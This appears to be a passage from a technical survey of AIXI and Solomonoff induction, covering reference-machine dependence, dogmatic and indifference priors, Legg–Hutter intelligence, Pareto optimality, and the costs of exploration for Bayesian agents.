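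The two readings can disagree when the lowest reward is not 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step t have weight 2^(−t). Always choosing action 1 has value 1. Always choosing action 2 has value 2/3 if the lost probability is read as death. If it is read as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, which adds 2/3 and makes action 2 the better choice, with value 4/3. If rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, the worst continuation gives −1 forever, so under the ignorance reading the agent no longer has a reason to seek the end of the interaction. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

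### Worlds that contain AIXI

Although the mixture belongs to its own class of hypotheses, a world that contains another AIXI agent does not, because AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that dominance then fails, so the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth no longer applies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players of a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, provided each gives the truth positive weight. AIXI agents that face each other don't meet that condition, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them either.

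Adding AIXI's policy to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the other player's mixture and best policy would then change, and the new policy might again fall outside the first player's class.

The mixture could instead predict the agent's own actions along with its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tests this idea on an environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some uncomputable series of actions, the mixture never becomes reliably certain that the percept will match the action. Rescaling the mixture into a probability distribution restores learning in deterministic environments. Whether the agent would ever choose such a series of actions is unknown.

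A more successful repair uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that the environments computable with such an oracle include some that contain the Bayes-optimal agents for that same class. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so, as Wyeth and Hutter note, this version of AIXI is easier to approximate than the original. However, every agent must use the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes as hard to justify.

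### Is the ideal a standard to approximate?

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" for induction systems, and several projects have tried to approach it. In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built Monte Carlo AIXI, which replaces the universal mixture with a smaller computable one and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on data from programs of limited length and running time, aiming to teach them universal prediction.

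Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two common defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the prior depends on the reference machine by saying that mixtures based on different machines converge as data accumulates. They answer the objection that the mixture is uncomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. But those approximations need not converge with one another, so the first reply doesn't cover them. On the sequence 010101…, for example, the toy mixture of a coin and two deterministic rules approaches certainty about the next bit, while Laplace's rule stays near 1/2.

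Sterkenburg objects that "approximation" means very little here. For any computable predictor, including Laplace's rule, one can design a universal machine on which that predictor is the only program to run within the chosen limits, so every computable predictor approximates some universal mixture. But no computable predictor keeps the property that made the mixture an ideal, because Putnam's argument shows that each one fails on some computable sequence. The theory also doesn't determine which approximations are better in the short term, and Sterkenburg thinks it offers little practical advice beyond including as many hypotheses as possible.

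Li and Teng provide part of the missing guidance. They call a predictor ρ close to the mixture if the divergence D(ξ‖ρ) is at most η bits over the whole sequence. This divergence is an average over data from the mixture, and an environment with complexity K supplies only about 2^(−K) of that data. A predictor can therefore do very badly in that environment while still being close to the mixture. Li and Teng show that the predictor's total expected squared error in that environment is at most of order K + η·2^K.

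If η is 0.001 and K is 20, the second term is about 1,049, while the exact mixture's error is at most 13.9. The term doubles with each bit of complexity, so it is only about 1 at K = 10.

Li and Teng also prove that errors of this order occur in infinitely many environments. Suppose the mixture gives probability 2^(−20) to the opening stretch of a deterministic sequence, and ρ predicts 1/2 for each of the 1,048 bits after that opening but otherwise copies the mixture. Only about one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture starts with that opening, so the change adds less than 0.001 bits of divergence on data from the mixture. In the environment that produces this sequence, the opening always occurs, and the change adds a squared error of 524.

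ρ does much better on average. If environments occur with their prior probabilities, the expected excess error of ρ over the mixture is at most η ln 2, or about 0.0007 in this example. By this measure, a smaller η is better, which partly answers Sterkenburg's objection.

However, no computable predictor can keep η finite forever. On the sequence that Putnam's procedure builds against it, the predictor's squared error is at least 1/2 at every step. If η stayed finite, Li and Teng's bound would make the total squared error finite. Their bound implies that η must eventually grow at least in proportion to the length of the data. For a complex predictor, this growth can be extremely slow because Putnam's sequence has very little weight, so η could stay small over any realistic length.

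The average also depends on the reference machine, since the machine determines the prior. Suppose ρ approximates the mixture for one machine, but environments are drawn from another machine's prior. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, Li and Teng bound the average excess error by a term of order c + 4^c·η. For c = 10 and η = 0.001, 4^c·η is about 1,049.

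## Why does the choice of reference machine matter more for AIXI than for prediction?

The constant c in Li and Teng's bound is finite for any two universal machines. This is the invariance theorem, and its proof is short. Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can imitate V, some string of bits makes U treat the rest of its input exactly as V would. Let c be the length of the shortest such string. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then that string followed by p is a program for x on U, so

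K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, for every x.

Swapping U and V gives the reverse bound, with its own constant. The string acts as a compiler or interpreter, so c is often called the compiler constant.

A constant of 100 bits lets prior weights differ by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. In prediction, even this factor adds at most 69.3 to the bound on total squared error, because the bound is K(μ) ln 2. The difference in predictions also shrinks with more data. Swapping the toy mixture's 3-bit and 5-bit codes reversed its prediction after 01, but after eight alternating bits the two versions assign probabilities of 0.996 and 0.985 to the next bit being 0.

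Real constants may well exceed 100 bits. Kolmogorov hoped that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, and Levin thought that a careful construction could reduce this to tens. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) note that an interpreter for a language like Pascal once fitted into several kilobytes, and they use this rough analogy to suggest constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. Purpose-built languages give smaller constants. John Tromp compressed a universal program in combinatory logic, a minimal programming language, to 425 bits.

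Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, using a string that records a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine gives this string a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The machine can be modified to output the string if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise to ignore that bit and run as before. The modified machine is still universal, yet it gives the string a probability above 1/2. A predictor that uses it would start by giving the string far too much probability, but the first observed bit that differs from the string would rule it out. Every other program is only one bit longer, so the modification adds only about one bit to the predictor's total log loss.

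### A prior that enforces any policy

Data can correct a prior only if the agent receives them, and AIXI's actions affect which data it receives. Leike and Hutter exploit this in what they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and a small positive number ε, and define an environment ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first deviation, ν gives reward 0 forever. The new mixture is

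ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The environment ν belongs to the class of hypotheses, because ξ belongs to it and a program can check whether each action follows π. The sum ξ′ is also a universal mixture, since every environment keeps ε/2 of its old weight and ν gains an additional weight of 1/2. Some universal machine therefore has ξ′ as its mixture.

Let ε be 0.1, so that ν has weight 0.5 and ξ has weight 0.05. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so the posterior probability of ν stays at 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. Following π is worth the same under ξ′ as under ξ, because ν and ξ agree about it. Deviating is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most 0.091 under ξ′. AIXI therefore follows π whenever π is worth more than 0.1 under ξ.

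Along π, ξ′ equals 0.5ξ + 0.05ξ = 0.55ξ. The factor 0.55 cancels in the ratio that gives each prediction, so AIXI predicts every percept exactly as it would with ξ. Changing from ξ to ξ′ adds a total of 0.86 bits to the log loss (minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to the data), however long AIXI runs.

Suppose that one lever gives a reward of 0.6 per pull and another gives 1, and that the agent can switch between them at any time. If ξ leads AIXI to try both levers early on, it soon finds the better one. Let π be the policy "always pull the first lever". AIXI with ξ′ never pulls the second lever, provided that ξ's estimate of π's value stays above 0.1. Both agents come to predict their own percepts correctly, with almost the same bound on total error, but they act differently forever. The two-door example needed an irreversible choice and odds of 19 to 1 against the better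 door. Neither is necessary here, because the prior itself gives enough weight to an irreversible loss to deter the agent from trying the second lever.

Leike and Hutter show that this works for every computable policy. For any margin, some universal mixture gives AIXI a value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. Discounting makes rewards after some step negligible, and only finitely many histories are possible up to that step, so one can choose ε below the policy's lowest value on those histories. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the result holds for every policy, because a finite table can store it.

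The result covers tasks as simple as sequence prediction. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise, and π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI can then keep following π and average 1/3, although random guessing would average 1/2.

An agent that cares only about the next reward can stop following π in this task. If the sequence is deterministic, the mixture learns to predict when π's next guess will be wrong. At such a step π is worth almost nothing to this agent, so it loses almost nothing by deviating. An agent with a longer horizon keeps following π because it also counts the rewards that π will earn later.

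A growing horizon can also help if the class of environments is smaller. Leike discusses ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action, and the agent can always get back to any state. In this class, AIXI's value converges to the optimum if its horizon keeps growing, because no penalty for deviating can last forever. If the horizon is bounded, however, a long enough penalty has the same effect as a permanent one, and a dogmatic prior can again keep AIXI from deviating.

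The indifference prior makes AIXI's choices arbitrary. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m steps, it uses a reference machine that reads m extra bits before each program. The machine flips the agent's action at step k if the kth extra bit is 1, then passes the result to the program. Since the extra bits are fair coin flips, the program receives random actions whatever the agent does. The percepts therefore don't depend on the agent's choices, and every policy has the same expected reward. The construction fails if the agent's lifetime increases beyond m while the machine stays the same.

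Leike adds a third case, the Gödel prior, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl runs only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate the reward they can achieve. Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic as it runs, and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the machine behaves exactly like the original. But a proof that any program's estimates are sound would now also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl has no programs to run.

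### Is AIXI still optimal in some sense?

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy is its expected discounted reward in each environment, averaged with the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν before the interaction starts. This sum is the value of π under the universal mixture, which AIXI maximises by definition. AIXI therefore has the highest possible intelligence, as long as the measure and the agent use the same machine.

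If AIXI and the measure that scores it use different machines, AIXI can score almost as badly as any agent could. A computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the minimum by storing enough of the first actions of an agent that minimises reward, and a dogmatic prior for that policy makes AIXI score nearly as low. Changing the measure's machine while keeping AIXI's fixed can also give AIXI a low score. Suppose the new machine gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where the reward is always 0 if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always 1 otherwise. AIXI then scores at most ε, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. On a suitable machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory of intelligence".

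Pareto optimality does not depend on the weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it.

Suppose that a policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then after some history that both can produce, at a time when later rewards still count, π takes an action a and σ takes a different one. Consider an environment that replays the percepts of this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is a and 0 forever if it isn't. In this environment π gets more reward than σ, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program stores only one history and one action.

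Every policy is Pareto optimal, whichever reference machine is used. Legg–Hutter intelligence does rank policies, but the ranking depends on the machine.

### The search for a natural machine

The machines behind these priors look contrived, which suggests admitting only natural ones. One test is to require short compilers in both directions between a candidate machine and an ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for their own constructions:

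| Prior | Bits U needs to run the bad machine | Bits the bad machine needs to run U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference prior's construction uses a million bits in the second direction, so the test would reject it. The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude. With ε = 0.1, the second compiler takes 4 bits, and the first is short if π is as simple as "always pull the first lever". A limit of 10 bits on the second compiler would still allow a prior that makes AIXI follow π until π's value fell to about 0.001. The test also assumes that U itself is natural, so it still depends on a choice of machine.

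Müller tried to do without such a starting point. In the million-bit example, the modified machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the modified one. Müller therefore proposed that unnatural machines are hard to emulate, and defined a random walk over all universal machines. At each step the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine whose behavior it then imitates on the rest of its input. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the fraction of time spent at each machine converged to a fixed distribution, that distribution would give the machines natural weights.

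No stationary distribution exists over the set of all universal machines. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. A walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28% chance of never leaving it, so it may never return to its starting point. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution, but permuting their output strings gives another set that works equally well. Müller interprets the permutation as renaming the objects that the strings describe, and argues that this ambiguity will arise in every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

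A stricter definition of universality doesn't narrow the choice of machine much either. A machine is optimal in Kolmogorov's sense if its complexities exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Solomonoff's stricter definition requires the machine to imitate every other machine after reading a suitable prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for plain complexity, which doesn't require self-delimiting programs, both definitions allow the same complexity functions. In any optimal machine, programs that begin with a long enough run of zeros are never the shortest for any string, so one can reassign them to imitate a universal machine without changing any string's complexity. For probabilities, the stricter definition does exclude some functions, such as Wood and colleagues' counterexample, but it doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior, which is a universal mixture.

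Another idea is to average over all universal machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* shows that this gives the same class of priors. An average of universal mixtures is a universal mixture, because it is a weighted sum of weighted sums. Conversely, every universal mixture, including the dogmatic ones, equals such an average for some positive weights on the machines. The prior then depends on the choice of weights instead of the choice of machine. If some class of machines is better suited to induction, weights that favour it need a justification beyond being positive and lower semicomputable.

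Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that one can make any sequence long by putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of it. This is a good answer for prediction, but for AIXI it rules out only the dogmas that the data contradict. If the added history includes deviations from π that went unpunished, ν is eliminated. But if the agent merely reads a library while following π, ν assigns the library the same probability as ξ does, and ν's posterior stays at 0.91. One can also design a dogma after seeing the library, by choosing a policy that agrees with every action so far and punishing only later deviations from it.

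### Exploration and its cost

A dogma persists because AIXI never tests it, so a more direct remedy is to make the agent explore even when exploring has a lower expected value under its prior. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment in the class, whichever reference machine is used. This result requires that the agent's effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of its discounted future reward, grow more slowly than time.

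Leike proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, without the condition on the horizon, showing that the agent's expected shortfall goes to zero. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, each draw has about a 1-in-11 chance of coming from the ξ part of the mixture instead of ν. Once such a draw leads the agent to deviate and the agent receives a reward, that reward permanently rules out ν.

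The machine still affects how long this takes. If ε is 2^(−100), the chance per draw is about 2^(−100), so the agent can expect to wait about 10^30 draws. The waiting time here grows exponentially with the compiler constant, while the bound on prediction error grows only in proportion to it.

Exploration can also lose reward on ordinary reference machines. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayesian agent that discounts later rewards strongly enough stays with the first lever, and over 100 pulls it gets 1 less than if it had always pulled the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less. Leike shows that an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop exploring for good. It must explore for a whole effective horizon infinitely often, since the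 environment may change after any step.

Traps are worse, because one exploratory action can lose the agent all later reward. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The risk is acceptable if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Leike proves that in such environments, under mild conditions on discounting, if an agent's expected shortfall goes to zero, so does its average loss of reward per step compared with the best informed policy.

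An agent that cannot recover from its mistakes cannot guarantee good performance in every environment. Suppose that in one environment the first action decides between reward 1 forever and reward 0 forever, and that a second environment swaps the two actions. Whichever action the agent takes first, it gets reward 0 forever in one of the two environments. The agent has no data before it chooses and cannot correct the choice afterwards, so only the prior can guide it, and the prior depends on the reference machine.
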